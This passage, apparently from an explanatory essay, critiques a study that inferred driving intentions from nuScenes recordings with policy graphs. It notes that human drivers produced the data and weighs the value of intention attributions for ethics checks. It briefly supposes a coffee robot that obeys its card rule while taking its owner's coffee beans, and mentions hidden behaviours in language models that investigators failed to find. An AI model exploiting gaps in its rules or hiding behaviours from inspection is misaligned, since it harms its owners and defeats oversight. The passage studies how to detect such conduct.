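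A proof also depends on the checker's assumptions about the inputs. If its designers assume that Ann can never withdraw her permission, the proof doesn't cover what the robot would do if she did. But people can at least read such assumptions and argue about them. If the robot does use Ann's card, they can look up what it believed at the time and establish that using the card was an accident.

### Checking intentions from recordings

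Montese and colleagues tried to check driving without access to any stored beliefs. They built a policy graph from 830 recorded scenes in the public nuScenes dataset. The graph estimates how likely an agent is to fulfil a given desire. Each scene lasts about 20 seconds and has two snapshots per second. The researchers described each snapshot with eleven predicates, such as the car's speed and whether a pedestrian or stop sign was ahead.

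The car's possible desires included safe ones, such as keeping in lane and braking for pedestrians, and unsafe ones, such as accelerating towards a cyclist at high speed. The car was counted as intending to fulfil a desire whenever it had at least a 50% chance of doing so.

| Desire | Share of time with the intention | Chance of fulfilling it |
|---|---|---|
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
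| Braking or stopping for pedestrians at a crossing | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignoring a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

The researchers could attribute at least one intention, safe or unsafe, to the car 75.7% of the time. This is barely more than the figure for safe intentions alone, so the two kinds must have overlapped at least 5.9% of the time. Nearly every time the car had an unsafe intention, it also had a safe one. For example, it might have kept in its lane while driving past a stop sign. The first row therefore doesn't mean that the driving was safe about three quarters of the time.

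The figure for stop signs is also less alarming than it looks. A driver counts as "ignoring" a stop sign if they are moving near it, no relevant traffic light is present, and they do anything other than brake or stop. A careful driver who coasts towards the sign for half a second before braking meets this definition, and one who has stopped properly and is pulling away might too. The definition also doesn't require the driver to have noticed the sign, and it can't distinguish the few drivers whose goal is to ignore it from those who do so as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

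The same definitions help explain why, at night, the car never had an intention either to stop for a stop sign or to ignore one. Montese and colleagues suggest that the car's vision may have been worse in the dark, that the labels may be inaccurate, or that the night scenes may come from areas without stop signs. But a car moving near a stop sign must either brake or not, so at least one of the two has a probability of 50% or more. Since neither intention ever appeared, the night recordings must contain practically no moments in which the car was moving near a stop sign included in the researchers' data. We therefore can't learn anything from this result about how the car behaves at stop signs in the dark.

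The dataset doesn't record the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers assumed that every light was red. On that assumption, the car fulfilled its intention to brake or stop 83.6% of the time. They acknowledge that most of the remaining 16.4% were probably green lights, but a car that ran a red light would look the same, so the graph can't be used to check whether the car stops at red lights, one of the most important rules of the road.

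In another scene, the car began to move into the lane on its left before the graph showed the intention to do so. The researchers discovered that the map was missing part of a lane divider, so their description of the car's position was wrong. They reasonably present this as a success, since the method helped them find an error in the data, but they found it by comparing the graph with the real scene. Somebody who had only the graph might have concluded that the car changed lanes without intending to.

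The car then braked when another car cut in without signalling. The list of desires did not include avoiding obstacles, so the method could explain the braking only by a 20% chance that it would slightly increase the car's intention to move left, by 0.008.

### Who was driving?

The cars used to collect the nuScenes dataset carried the sensors of a self-driving car, but humans drove them. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) say in *nuScenes Revisited* that expert drivers drove the cars "non-autonomously". This is good evidence because Holger Caesar is an author of both that paper and *nuScenes*, which introduced the dataset. Montese and colleagues nevertheless present their work as explaining the behaviour of an autonomous vehicle, and Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) emphasise in *nuScenes* that they collected the data with an autonomous vehicle approved for public roads.

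The intentions in the table are therefore those of human drivers. The study shows that policy graphs can be built from real traffic, which is much messier than a game kitchen. It doesn't show that they can reveal the intentions of an opaque AI system, because no such system was driving. The car's own vision also can't explain how it behaved at night, since the drivers relied on their own sight. If several people took turns driving, the graph mixes their habits and may attribute intentions to the car that no single driver had.

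Nobody seems to have compared the reasons a policy graph produces with the reasons human drivers give. Researchers could record people driving, ask them straight afterwards why they braked or didn't stop, and see how often the graph produces the same reasons. People's reports of their own reasons are not always right, but they would be a better standard of comparison than the graph's own probabilities.

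The figures also don't measure how often people drive unsafely in general. Caesar and colleagues picked 1,000 interesting scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving, and deliberately included dangerous situations such as jaywalking and other people's incorrect behaviour.

### Do the attributions improve the check?

The driving study doesn't test whether attributing intentions makes ethical checks easier, because it has no comparison with a simpler check. Each unsafe desire is a list of situations and a list of actions. A short program could search the recordings for those combinations without attributing any intentions, and it would find every moment when the car drove past a stop sign without braking.

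Intentions could still add something before a violation happens or when an attempt fails. If the graph shows that a car approaching a crossing is 85% likely not to brake, a safety system might be able to stop it in time. Any accurate forecast would allow this, whether or not we call it an intention. If a car aims for the puddle but the pedestrian jumps back and stays dry, a list of harmful outcomes would not include the attempt, but most people would want to know about it, as Young and Saxe's results on failed attempts suggest.

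Model checkers and policy graphs can find only violations that someone has defined. A car that follows an ambulance closely to get through traffic faster might pass every test on Montese and colleagues' list. The coffee robot could follow the rule about Ann's card and still take her coffee beans. Looking for problems without a list is harder, and investigators who tried to find hidden behaviours in language models this way often failed.

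A wrong attribution can also make a check worse than one based only on actions. It can lead people to excuse an agent, as when they accept that a car failed to see a pedestrian it had detected, or to accuse one that did nothing wrong. False accusations are a particular problem when bad intentions are rare. Suppose that cars soak 200 pedestrians, 10 of them on purpose, and that an observer correctly identifies 80% of the deliberate cases but wrongly sees malice in 10% of the others. The observer will make 8 correct accusations and 19 false ones, so about 70% will be false.

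For rules about serious harm, it may therefore be safer to investigate every violation, whatever the agent seems to have intended, and use the attributions to decide what to repair. An engineer who wrongly believes that a car doesn't detect objects well will waste time on its cameras, but the violation will still be investigated.

To test the expected gain, researchers could train simulated cars with known goals and faults. Some would soak pedestrians on purpose, some would do it to save time, and some would fail to detect them. One group of checkers would see only what each car did and what happened. A second group would also see the beliefs and intentions that an observer had attributed to the car, and a third would instead see equally detailed attributions taken from a different car. All three groups would judge which cars had broken a rule against knowingly soaking pedestrians. If the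 second group caught more of the cars that broke the rule than the first group did, without wrongly accusing more of the others, the attributions would have helped. The third group's results would show how much incorrect attributions worsen the checkers' judgments.
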